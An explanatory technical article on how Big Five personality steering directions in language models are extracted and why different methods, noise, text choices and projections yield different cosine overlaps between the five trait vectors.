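# Geometry and Correlation of Big Five Steering Directions in Language Models

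## Big Five traits, steering directions and the angle between them

Psychologists describe differences in personality along five broad dimensions, called the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Written language carries traces of all five. A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can write like an outgoing person or a withdrawn one. Researchers can shift it from one to the other without retraining it or rewording the prompt, using a method called steering. They derive a separate vector for each trait from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and add a multiple of that vector back in while the model writes. In some published measurements the five vectors point in roughly unrelated directions, and in others they overlap heavily.

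### The five traits and how researchers score them

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) asked a model everyday questions while steering it towards the high or low pole of one trait. Fragments of its answers illustrate the traits.

| Trait | Situation | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Trying new painting styles | "I'm never afraid to step out of my comfort zone" | "I usually just stick to what I know best" |
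| Conscientiousness | Writing a test essay | A six-step plan, from understanding the topic to proofreading | "I guess I should just wing it!" |
| Extraversion | Two free hours | Meets friends at a café | Reads a book alone |
| Agreeableness | A friend arrives late to help | "I'm glad he finally arrived!" | "I don't need anyone's help" |
| Neuroticism | Spoiling a surprise party | "I didn't mean to ruin everything!" | "I'm sure we can still make the most of the day" |

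The table shows only part of the low-conscientiousness answer, which goes on to become a rant about hating essays, with "I'll probably fail! Everyone fails!" in the middle. A rater would be unlikely to give that passage the lowest neuroticism score, even though the researchers were steering conscientiousness.

Some of this mixing already occurs in ordinary writing. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier research on bloggers' vocabulary: extraverts favour social and positive words, agreeable writers favour affectionate words and avoid negative ones, and neurotic writers use many words for negative emotion. A cheerful sentence can therefore be a sign of several traits. They also built a dataset of 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 per trait, in which the same remark receives a high-trait reply and a low-trait reply. Bhandari's group computed its trait directions from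 this dataset, so any regular difference between the high and low replies can end up in those directions.

Researchers usually measure these traits in people with a questionnaire. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of questionnaire items, and its 50-item form has ten short statements for each trait. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Agreement with "Am the life of the party" counts towards extraversion, but agreement with "Don't talk a lot" counts against it, so scorers reverse the ratings for items of the second kind, turning a 5 into a 1. They then add the ten ratings to get a trait score between 10 and 50.

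Language models can fill in the same questionnaire. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer it as 406 fictional characters. As Tony Soprano, the model disagreed that it felt little concern for others, which scores 4 points for agreeableness because the item is reverse-scored. As Logan Roy, the patriarch of *Succession*, it strongly agreed, which scores 1. Free text can't be scored this way, so researchers usually have a second language model judge how strongly a passage expresses a trait.

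### Directions in the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. In Llama-3-8B, a common choice in personality studies, it has 4,096.

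Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating this whole space, together with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. No single entry of the vector is special, so a direction, meaning a fixed combination of all the entries, is a more natural place to look for a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that high-level concepts correspond to such directions. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a practical version, in which moving the activation along the direction makes the model more likely to express the concept. The hypothesis has known exceptions, and Frising and Balcells say they used linear directions for simplicity. When they projected activations onto their directions, adjectives for the high pole of each trait separated cleanly from those for the low pole, which gives the hypothesis some support in the case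 of personality.

A trait direction points from the low pole of a trait to its high pole. Researchers get one by subtracting the mean activation on low-trait texts from the mean on high-trait texts (a difference-of-means direction), or by fitting the weights that best predict a trait score from activations (a regression direction). Steering then replaces the residual stream h at some layer with

h + αv

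where v is the trait direction and α is a number the experimenter picks. A positive α pushes towards the high pole and a negative one towards the low pole, and all later layers carry on from the altered vector. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, report a clean case. With their vector for "outgoing", the judge rated the text 23 out of 100 at α = −1, 45 without steering, 85 at α = 1 and 98 at α = 2.

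Values of α do not carry over from one study to another, because the length of v, the number of steered layers and the model all vary. Frising and Balcells got gibberish when α was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Bhandari and colleagues, who scale each vector to length one, used values from 4 to 12.

### Cosine similarity and its chance baseline

The overlap between two trait directions u and v is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

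cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Dividing it by both vectors' lengths gives their overlap, which doesn't depend on scale. An overlap of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at a right angle, or orthogonal. For example, u = (3, 4, 0) and v = (0, 3, 4) have a dot product of 3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4 = 12 and each has length 5, so their overlap is 12/25 = 0.48, an angle of about 61 degrees. Doubling v doubles both the dot product and the length of v, so the overlap stays at 0.48.

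If u and v are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.48, steering an activation 10 units along u also moves it 4.8 units along v. An experimenter who adds one unit of each vector, hoping to raise both traits by one unit, moves the activation 1.48 units along each direction.

A cosine of 0.48 between two random directions would be unremarkable in three dimensions but extraordinary in 4,096. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine equals the first entry of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.58 for d = 3 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. Five random directions form ten pairs, and in 4,096 dimensions all ten cosines would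 lie within 0.047 of zero about 97% of the time.

Two vectors with an overlap of 0.2 are about 78 degrees apart, close to a right angle, and only 4% of the squared length of one lies along the other. Even so, this overlap is nearly thirteen standard deviations from the value expected by chance.

Random directions are a weak baseline here, though, because they spread over all 4,096 dimensions and a model's activations may not. Elhage and colleagues found token embeddings concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. If the differences between high-trait and low-trait texts lay within a hundred dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.1 and an overlap of 0.2 would be unremarkable. Exceeding the 1/√d baseline shows that two directions are not a random pair, but they could still share only a feature unrelated to personality, such as informal writing.

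### Correlation, overlap and cross-trait effects

Papers in this area use the word "correlation" for three different quantities. The first is the ordinary correlation between trait scores, which measures whether people in a population who score high on one trait tend to score high on another. The second is overlap, the cosine between two trait vectors from one model, which can be computed without a population. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes these cosines as "significant intrinsic correlations" between trait vectors. The third is the cross-trait effect, the change in a text's rating on one trait when the experimenter steers the model on another. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* summarises such effects as correlations and compares them directly with the consensus that the human traits are not orthogonal.

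It is clearer to use "correlation" for scores and "overlap" for directions. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) builds one matrix of cosines between directions and another of correlations between people's scores, then tests whether the two matrices are similar. This test is informative only because neither matrix determines the other.

Suppose a model represents agreeableness and conscientiousness along axes at right angles. If it is given descriptions of characters among whom the kind ones are mostly also tidy, the two scores will correlate strongly while the axes stay at right angles. (Whether a given extraction method would recover those axes is a separate problem.) Similarly, if the model represents the two traits along directions with a small angle between them, choosing characters whose scores are uncorrelated does not widen the angle.

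Overlap between directions does not determine how steering changes behaviour either, because later layers transform the altered vector in nonlinear ways, the model picks tokens, and a judge then rates the text. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) forced all five directions in Llama-3-8B to zero overlap and then steered openness. Between low and high steering, the openness rating rose by 2.9 points on a five-point scale, and the neuroticism rating still fell by 3.0. Directions can also overlap without any visible effect. The model that Feng and colleagues steered scored 93.5 out of 100 for dependability before steering, and the dependability vector itself raised that only to 93.7. Spillover from another trait would have been just as hard to detect.

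Cross-trait effects also differ from overlap and correlation in that they can be asymmetric. The overlap between agreeableness and neuroticism is the same in either order, as is their correlation. But when Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim steered agreeableness in a second model, Ministral-8B, the neuroticism rating changed by 3.3 points, while steering neuroticism changed no other trait by more than 1.2. This is partly because the neuroticism vector barely worked in that model, changing its own trait by 0.7.

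Cross-trait effects also don't show how the traits correlate among people. A judge that scores cheerful text higher on every good quality would produce these effects in text from any source, regardless of the correlations in a human sample.

### Which way neuroticism points

Some studies compute a direction for neuroticism and others for emotional stability, which is the same trait scored in reverse. The IPIP form scores emotional stability, and Frising and Balcells follow it, while Bhandari's group uses neuroticism. Switching from one to the other multiplies the vector by −1, which reverses the sign of its overlap with each of the other four directions and leaves the remaining six pairwise overlaps unchanged. Correlations between trait scores change sign in the same way.

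The choice of which end of a trait counts as positive can change how a result looks. In the overlaps that Bhandari and colleagues published in 2025, the four that involve neuroticism are all negative, between −0.41 and −0.55, and the other six are all positive. The average of the ten is 0.01, which makes the directions look independent. Reversing neuroticism makes all ten overlaps positive and raises the average to 0.39, although the geometry is the same. Averaging absolute values avoids this problem because reversing a direction changes only the signs of its overlaps.

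Feng and colleagues compute ten vectors, one for each pole of the five traits, and report a positive similarity between "nervous" and "careless". Careless is the low pole of conscientiousness, so this result roughly corresponds to a negative overlap between neuroticism and conscientiousness, or a positive one between emotional stability and conscientiousness. The correspondence is only approximate because a separately computed "careless" vector need not be the exact reverse of the "dependable" one.

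### Approximately orthogonal or geometrically dependent

Frising and Balcells describe their five directions as approximately orthogonal, as do Feng and colleagues, though they report exceptions. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* finds nearly orthogonal Big Five vectors across three model families. But Bhandari and colleagues call their directions "neither orthogonal nor independent", and Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim report "substantial geometric dependence" in their 2026 paper.

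Part of this disagreement is about wording. An overlap of 0.2 can fairly be described as approximately orthogonal, based on the angle, or as clearly dependent, based on the chance baseline. But the 2025 overlaps include 0.68 between extraversion and openness, an angle of 47 degrees, which is too far from 90 degrees to call approximately orthogonal. The measurements themselves therefore also differ, and that difference needs explaining.

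The angle between trait directions matters to anyone who wants to change one trait alone. A developer who steers an assistant to be more talkative may also make it more imaginative. The problem grows when steering several traits at once, because the common method is to add their vectors together. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that this method was reported to succeed with vectors that were approximately orthogonal. A large overlap means the intervention already mixes traits before the model processes it, though zero overlap would not guarantee that only the intended trait changes, as the openness experiment shows.

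Overlap between trait directions also affects measurement. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's traits by projecting its activations onto trait directions of length one. With an overlap of 0.68 between the extraversion and openness directions, moving an activation 10 units along the extraversion direction also increases its openness projection by 6.8 units, even if nothing about openness has changed. Researchers can calculate each trait's separate contribution from all five projections and the ten pairwise overlaps, but not from a single projection.

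## How the extraction method changes the angle

Three researchers can correctly compute overlaps of 0.55, 0 and 1 between the same two traits from the same activations and trait scores. Their results differ because they used different formulas to turn activations into directions, and the formulas estimate different things.

### Three formulas

In symbols, a difference-of-means direction is

v = μ_high − μ_low

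where each μ is the mean activation of one group of texts. If the texts come in pairs, such as two replies to the same remark, v equals the average of the pairwise differences. Whatever the two texts in a pair share then cancels, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that no other fixed vector, added to the low-trait activations, brings them closer on average to their high-trait partners in squared distance. This is the familiar fact that a mean minimises squared error, and it holds whether or not v contains things besides the intended trait. Bhandari and colleagues use a variant. They standardise the activations of 5,000 high and 5,000 low texts per trait, scale the difference at each layer to length one, and take a weighted sum over layers.

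A regression direction is the weight vector w in

s ≈ w · a + b

where s is the trait score and a the activation. With numerical scores, researchers choose w and b to minimise the squared prediction error. With high and low labels they usually use logistic regression, which converts w · a + b into the probability that a text is high-trait, and w is then perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Most implementations also penalise long weight vectors, a practice called regularisation.

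Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit vector along which a set of activations varies most. It is usually computed with a matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition (SVD). Some researchers apply PCA to the activations and others to the pairwise differences, but neither version uses trait scores to choose the direction. Im and Li describe an extreme case in which every high text sits at exactly the same offset from its low partner. The mean difference is then a perfect steering vector, but PCA on the differences finds no first component because they don't vary. Im and Li also found a milder version in real activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, where the two groups of texts differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector.

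### Two traits with correlated scores

A small model shows where the three numbers come from. Each text has a score s₁ for one trait and s₂ for another, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its activation is

a = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are unit vectors at right angles. This encoding keeps the traits completely separate. The texts do not, because their scores correlate at ρ, so texts with a score of s₁ on the first trait average ρs₁ on the second.

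Take the texts that are high on the first trait and subtract the mean of those that are low. If the two groups differ by Δ in s₁, they differ by ρΔ in s₂, and the result is proportional to u₁ + ρu₂. The same steps for the second trait give u₂ + ρu₁. The dot product of these two vectors is 2ρ and each has a squared length of 1 + ρ², so

cos = 2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

The overlap between the extracted directions is 0.20 for ρ = 0.1, 0.55 for ρ = 0.3 and 0.80 for ρ = 0.5. A fairly modest correlation in the texts produces a large overlap, even though the encoding has none.

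Regression gives 0 for any ρ, because the weights must satisfy w · a = s₁ for every text, and w = u₁ does so exactly.

If ρ is positive, PCA on the whole collection gives u₁ + u₂ as the first component, because the activations have variance 1 + ρ along it and only 1 − ρ along u₁ − u₂. Using this component for both traits would give an overlap of 1, while using the first component for one trait and the second for the other would give 0, but only because principal components are orthogonal by construction. Frising and Balcells found something like the first case in Llama 3.3 70B, where SVD directions for different traits tended to align with each other and were almost orthogonal to the regression directions.

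Now suppose u₁ and u₂ have a cosine of c. The regression weights for the first trait must respond to u₁ but not to u₂, which makes them proportional to u₁ − cu₂. Those for the second trait are likewise proportional to u₂ − cu₁. The dot product of these two vectors is −c(1 − c²) and each has a squared length of 1 − c², so their cosine is −c, the opposite of the cosine between u₁ and u₂.

| Method | Direction for trait 1 | Overlap with trait 2 | ρ = 0.3, c = 0 | ρ = 0.3, c = 0.3 |
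|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | u₁ + ρu₂ | (t + c)/(1 + tc), with t = 2ρ/(1 + ρ²) | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Regression without noise | u₁ − cu₂ | −c | 0 | −0.30 |
| First principal component of all texts | u₁ + u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The encoding itself | u₁ | c | 0 | 0.30 |

With only two traits and no noise, near-zero overlap between regression weights would mean that c is near zero, but this inference fails with five traits. Suppose all five encoding directions overlap by the same amount c. The weights for each trait must be unresponsive to the other four traits, and the overlap between any two weight vectors is −c/(1 + 3c). When c = 0.5, which puts the encoding directions 60 degrees apart, that overlap is only −0.2. It never falls below −0.25, however close together the five directions lie. Near-zero overlap between regression weights is therefore poor evidence that a model encodes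 the traits separately.

Regularisation also changes the overlap. Penalising the squared length of the weight vector acts like adding variance λ to the activations in every direction. In the model with orthogonal encoding and ρ = 0.3, the overlap between the weight vectors is 0 without a penalty, 0.31 when λ equals the variance of one trait score, and close to 0.55 when λ is very large, where regression gives the same directions as difference of means. Real noise spread evenly over all directions has the same effect. Two studies that both report "regression directions" can therefore find different overlaps because their software applied different penalties.

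### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish patterns from filters in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A pattern shows how strongly a signal appears in each measurement channel, while a filter is the set of weights that extracts the signal from all the channels. Because a filter also has to cancel everything else, it can put large weights on channels that contain none of the signal.

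In their two-channel example, the channels average (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only the first channel carries information about the condition. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second channel can help cancel noise in the first. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the uninformative channel. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, against 0.83 for the first channel alone. The pattern is (1, 0), which is 63 degrees from these filter weights.

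A difference-of-means direction is a pattern, the average change in activations associated with a trait, whereas a regression direction is a filter that predicts the trait from activations while cancelling out other variation. The angle between two filters therefore depends partly on what each cancels out, which for a personality trait includes the other traits and the topic and style of the text.

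Haufe and colleagues also give a conversion from filters to patterns:

A = Σₐ W Σₛ⁻¹

W holds the weight vectors as columns, Σₐ is the covariance of the activations, and Σₛ is the covariance of the scores that the weights produce. In the two-trait model, converting both weight vectors together gives u₁ and u₂, whose overlap is c. Converting them one at a time gives the difference-of-means directions again, u₁ + ρu₂ and u₂ + ρu₁. The conversion is not specific to brain data, so a researcher with regression directions for all five traits could apply it before measuring angles.

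Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared classifier weights with the difference of means in image-recognition networks. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts, then measured how the activations changed when each feature was present. Classifier weights were better at separating images with the feature from images without it, but the difference of means pointed closer to the true change in every layer they examined. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) similarly argues that in language models, logistic regression can miss a feature's direction when another feature is not orthogonal to it. It also reports that difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

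In practice, directions from logistic regression and from mean differences can be very close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them in two models and reports average cosines of 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion. For honesty, the cosines were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest texts were harder to tell apart. A cosine of 0.98 is an angle of about 11.5 degrees, so if switching methods moved two traits' directions by that much each, the angle between them could change by at most 23 degrees. With a cosine of 0.80, the limit is 74 degrees, enough to make two strongly overlapping directions orthogonal.

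### Noise pulls overlaps towards zero

Every estimated direction is the true direction plus an error. In thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are almost orthogonal to each other and to both true directions. They add to the lengths of the vectors without adding to their dot product, so the cosine shrinks:

observed overlap ≈ true overlap × √(r₁r₂)

The reliability r of a direction is the expected cosine between two estimates of it made from separate sets of texts of the same size. Psychologists have used the same formula to correct correlations between test scores since Charles Spearman's work in 1904.

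Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out the size of the effect for difference of means. With n texts per group, d dimensions, and group means D standard deviations apart (using the spread in a single dimension), two estimates from separate halves of the data should agree at

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nD²/d

In a 1,536-dimensional Qwen model with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, D was between 33 and 61 and the two halves agreed at 0.98 to 0.99. But harmful and harmless requests are easy to separate. If D were one tenth of the smallest value in that range, κ would fall from 180 to 1.8, the two halves would agree at 0.31, and the full-sample reliability would be 0.47. A true overlap of 0.5 would then be measured as 0.24.

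The simplest way to reduce noise in a steering vector is to use more samples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), mean-difference vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with those from 500 pairs for most of the 36 datasets, and using 150 pairs raised it above 0.95. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which somewhat inflates the cosines. Noise probably had little effect on Bhandari and colleagues' results. With 5,000 texts per pole, a separation of only a tenth of a standard deviation per dimension would give a reliability of 0.96, and any independent noise would have reduced the large overlaps they found.

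For each trait, Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted the regression to those averages. Scores run from 10 to 50, so each trait has at most 41 points in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Infinitely many weight vectors fit that few points perfectly. Least-squares software normally returns the shortest one, which also fits the chance variation in which characters share a score. With 406 characters, each score has about ten on average, and the rarest scores may belong to a single character.

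Averaging also makes regression sensitive to ρ. In large groups, the characters with score s₁ have a mean activation of s₁(u₁ + ρu₂), so all the points lie along the difference-of-means direction, and so does the shortest weight vector that fits them. The result of 0 in the table therefore doesn't apply to regression on these averages. With correlated scores and reliable estimates, these directions should have overlapped. The remaining explanations for their near-orthogonality are weak correlations among the characters' scores, noise, or an encoding whose own overlaps happen to offset the correlations.

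Two of their results show that the directions are not pure noise. The directions separated high-trait from low-trait adjectives, and those for the same trait aligned reasonably well across token positions. But all positions used the same characters, so errors from the choice of characters would also align. Even partial noise could hide an overlap. A reliability of 0.18 would reduce an overlap of 0.55 to 0.10, and a direction that noisy would still have a cosine of 0.42 with the true one, possibly enough to sort adjectives.

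Splitting the data would give an estimate of the true overlap between two traits. A researcher randomly divides the characters into halves A and B, computes every direction in each half, and measures how well the two versions of each trait agree. The estimate is the overlap between trait 1 in half A and trait 2 in half B, divided by the square root of the product of the two agreements. The traits come from opposite halves because directions computed from the same characters share errors that can raise or lower the cosine. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes this kind of correction for comparing neural representations. It combines the four cross-half values with a geometric mean. That would not work for overlaps that scatter around zero, where some values are negative, but an ordinary mean would.

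Correcting an overlap from the full sample instead requires the full-sample reliability, which the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r½/(1 + r½), estimates from the agreement between halves, r½. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) finds almost no correlation between language models in how irrelevant context changes their answers, and uses full-sample reliability to argue that noise does not explain this result. On one benchmark, all eight models had reliabilities of at least 0.75, so noise could have removed no more than a quarter of any real correlation. A near-zero overlap between trait directions needs the same check before it can support a claim that they are orthogonal.

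### What the texts contrast

The ρ in the two-trait model is a property of the texts, so researchers can change it by choosing different texts. For *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 500 statements as someone with a trait and 500 as someone with its opposite, for example "neurotic" and "not neurotic". This method did not control for the other four traits. If the model also writes neurotic people as disorganised and unfriendly, a difference of means will include all three traits.

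One solution is to select high and low texts with the same average on the other four traits, which leaves only u₁ in the difference. Another is to predict each entry of the activation from all five scores at once, which gives the same patterns as the joint conversion from filters. Frising and Balcells have all five scores for every character, so their data would allow this second method.

The angle also depends on whether the comparison text expresses the opposite pole or something neutral. Prompting a model to play an outgoing person adds both the trait and a component g, common to playing any character, to its activations. This component cancels if the high and low prompts both ask for role-play, but stays in all five directions if the low side is ordinary text without a persona. Suppose the traits are orthogonal to each other and to g. Any two directions will then have a cosine similarity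 of 0.2 if g is half as long as the trait component, and 0.5 if it is equally long. A study with a separate vector for each pole, like that of Feng and colleagues, can check for g. If both vectors are measured against neutral text, the outgoing and withdrawn vectors should be exact opposites when g is absent. Their cosine similarity would be −0.6 if g were half as long as the trait component, and 0 if it were equally long.

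Contrasting two poles does not remove a shared component that changes sign with the pole. Some of the vectors in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* come from prompts that ask whether a statement describes the model, with "Yes" or "No" already filled in as the answer. Classifiers separated these activations perfectly in every model, layer and trait, which the researchers attribute to the meanings of the two words. The difference between "Yes" and "No" is the same for every trait, so it would raise all the overlaps between the trait vectors.

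### Projection into fewer dimensions

Some pipelines alter the directions after extracting them. Bhandari and colleagues run PCA on the five trait directions, project each direction onto the first k components, and rescale it to length one. Three components held 93% to 96% of the variance in the four models they tabulate. Projecting onto those components discards little of the original vectors, but it limits the angles possible between them.

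Projecting five trait vectors into three dimensions forces some of them to overlap, because at most three vectors can be mutually orthogonal there. For n unit vectors in k dimensions, the squares of all n² cosines, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself, add up to at least n²/k. For five vectors in three dimensions, that total is at least 25/3. Subtracting the five 1s leaves at least 3.33 for the other 20 entries (each pair counts twice), or 0.167 per entry, so the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.41 whatever the traits are. In four dimensions the minimum is 0.25. A study therefore needs to report the overlaps measured before the projection.

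### Which directions steer

The angle matters most for directions that change what the model writes, and extraction methods differ greatly in how well their directions do this. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* compares six kinds of vector in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Four are logistic-regression weights, fitted with one of two penalties and with or without an intercept. The other two are mean differences. MDB is computed from the "Yes" and "No" prompts, and MDS from the statements themselves as replies to "Tell me about yourself". For each model and trait, the researchers increased the steering strength until the text stopped being fluent, then gave a win to the vector that had pushed the trait furthest, or to each tied vector.

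| Vector | Wins in open-ended answers | Wins on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| MDS | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| MDB | 1.2% | 28.6% |
| Four regression variants | 0.5–2.1% | 19.1–27.7% |

Using difference of means doesn't alone explain the MDS result, because MDB uses it too and did no better than the regression vectors in open-ended answers. MDS differs in the text it comes from, which is the full statements. All four regression variants used the "Yes" and "No" activations, so regression on the full statements was never tested. The scoring may also have helped MDS, since the classifier that rated the open-ended answers was trained on the same statements that produced the MDS vectors.

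Im and Li isolate the effect of the formula better by using the same texts, layer and token position for every method and tuning each method's strength separately. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, difference of means had the highest multiple-choice accuracy for all seven behaviours they tested, none of which is a Big Five trait. For corrigibility, it reached 90%, compared with 82% for classifier weights and 68% for PCA of the differences.

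*The Steerable Self*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares three interventions for steering the Big Five traits in small Llama models. Activation addition, which adds a difference-of-means direction, was the most consistent at both raising and lowering traits, and it increased the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Neither steering with probe weights nor ablation, which deletes the activation's component along a direction, had a reliable effect. Sheta's ICML talk *Not Neurotic Enough!*, which has a nearly identical abstract and probably describes the same project, adds that agreeableness and extraversion responded best and that neuroticism was hard to raise or lower.

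Consistent with this, Frising and Balcells' near-orthogonal regression directions shifted the model's choices between questionnaire statements but hardly changed its open-ended answers, and the SVD directions did not steer reliably at all. So difference of means steers best in these comparisons, but it also turns correlations in the training texts into overlap between the directions.

However, regression weights can steer personality under some conditions. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* uses them for all five traits and reports better control and more coherent text than simpler baselines. Its method fits the probes one after another, each on activations that the earlier vectors have shifted, so a trait's direction depends on which traits came before it.

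## Overlaps reported for the five directions

Published overlaps between Big Five directions range from near zero to about 0.75. The three studies that describe the angles in most detail used different models and texts, and one used a different formula.

| Study | Model | Texts | Formula | Size of the overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Five models, 4 to 24 billion parameters | Dialogue replies from BIG5-CHAT | Difference of means, averaged over layers | 0.04 to 0.68 |
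| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts describing 406 fictional characters | Regression on averaged activations | "Low cross-talk" |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | The model's own replies when told to show or avoid a trait | Difference of means at one layer | Up to 0.75 |

### The matrix from BIG5-CHAT

Bhandari and colleagues report the overlaps for all ten pairs of directions. They took activations at the last token of each reply and used a weighted sum over layers, with more weight on layers where the high-trait and low-trait replies were easier to separate.

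| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.000 | 0.334 | 0.246 | −0.554 | 0.373 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.036 | −0.411 | 0.334 |
| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | 1.000 | −0.456 | 0.682 |
| Neuroticism | −0.554 | −0.411 | −0.456 | 1.000 | −0.479 |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | −0.479 | 1.000 |

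Conscientiousness and extraversion are the only pair of directions close to a right angle. Reversing neuroticism to give emotional stability makes all ten overlaps positive, with an average of 0.39. Emotional stability then has the highest average overlap with the other traits (0.48) and conscientiousness the lowest (0.28).

Ten positive overlaps could mean that all five directions contain the same extra component, such as a generally upbeat tone. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports a shared component in 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned on a different behavioural trait. Researchers measured how each copy's activations had shifted on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between these shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that are opposites in behaviour. A single axis common to all the fine-tuned copies made up about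 52% of the length of each shift, which alone adds roughly 0.52², or 0.27, to every cosine.

A single shared component can't explain the BIG5-CHAT matrix, though. If it did, the overlap between two traits would be the product of the amounts of that component in their directions. The ratio of a trait's overlap with conscientiousness to its overlap with openness would then be the same for agreeableness and extraversion. It is 0.334/0.373 = 0.90 for agreeableness and 0.036/0.682 = 0.05 for extraversion, so extraversion and openness must share something that conscientiousness lacks.

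The participation ratio summarises the whole matrix as a number of dimensions. For n vectors of length one, it is n² divided by the sum of all n² squared cosines, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. Five orthogonal vectors score 5 and five identical ones score 1. The squares of the ten overlaps add up to

0.112 + 0.061 + 0.307 + 0.139 + 0.001 + 0.169 + 0.112 + 0.208 + 0.465 + 0.229 = 1.80

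Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the full sum is 5 + 2 × 1.80 = 8.60, and the participation ratio is 25/8.60 = 2.9. By this measure, the five directions are spread about as widely as three orthogonal ones. Reversing the neuroticism direction doesn't change the ratio.

### Three components against a baseline of 75%

Bhandari and colleagues also ran PCA on the five directions in four of their models and concluded that personality occupies a shared, low-dimensional subspace.

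| Model | First component | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | 27.5% | 15.6% | 96.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 53.8% | 29.1% | 13.5% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55.6% | 27.0% | 13.3% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.2% | 26.0% | 17.2% | 93.4% |

PCA normally starts by subtracting the mean of the vectors, which leaves five vectors that add up to zero and so fit into four dimensions. If the original vectors were orthogonal and equally long, each of the four components would explain 25% of the variance, and any three would explain 75%. The observed totals of 93% to 96% are therefore less striking than they would be against a baseline of 60%, which is what three of five equal dimensions would explain.

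The excess over 75% measures how uneven the overlaps are, not how large they are. If every pair of directions had an overlap of 0.9, subtracting the mean would remove nearly everything they share and leave small remainders spread evenly over four dimensions. Three components would again explain exactly 75%, so PCA can give the same result for heavily overlapping directions as for orthogonal ones.

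The PCA result also depends on which way the neuroticism vector points. In a calculation from the published matrix that treats all vectors as the same length, the first three components explain 93% of the variance. If emotional stability replaces neuroticism, they explain about 90%, and the first component's share falls from 50% to 44%. The first component therefore partly reflects the neuroticism vector pointing away from the other four.

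### Which model, and before or after projection

Bhandari and colleagues give the matrix in an appendix without naming the model. It may come from Qwen2.5-14B, because the PCA shares calculated from the matrix (50%, 27% and 16%) are closest to those for that model. Llama-3-8B, the study's main model, has a larger first component. The match isn't conclusive, because averaging over layers can leave the five vectors with different lengths, which changes the shares. The researchers also steered a fifth model, Gemma-3-4B, but give no shares for it.

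The published overlaps describe the five directions before projection, or after a projection that kept all five dimensions and changed nothing. If the vectors lay in fewer than five dimensions, the determinant of their cosine matrix, which is the squared volume they enclose, would be zero. It is 0.18, far too large to come from rounding. This rules out a projection into three dimensions, even though the root-mean-square overlap of 0.42 is close to the minimum of 0.41 that such a projection would impose.

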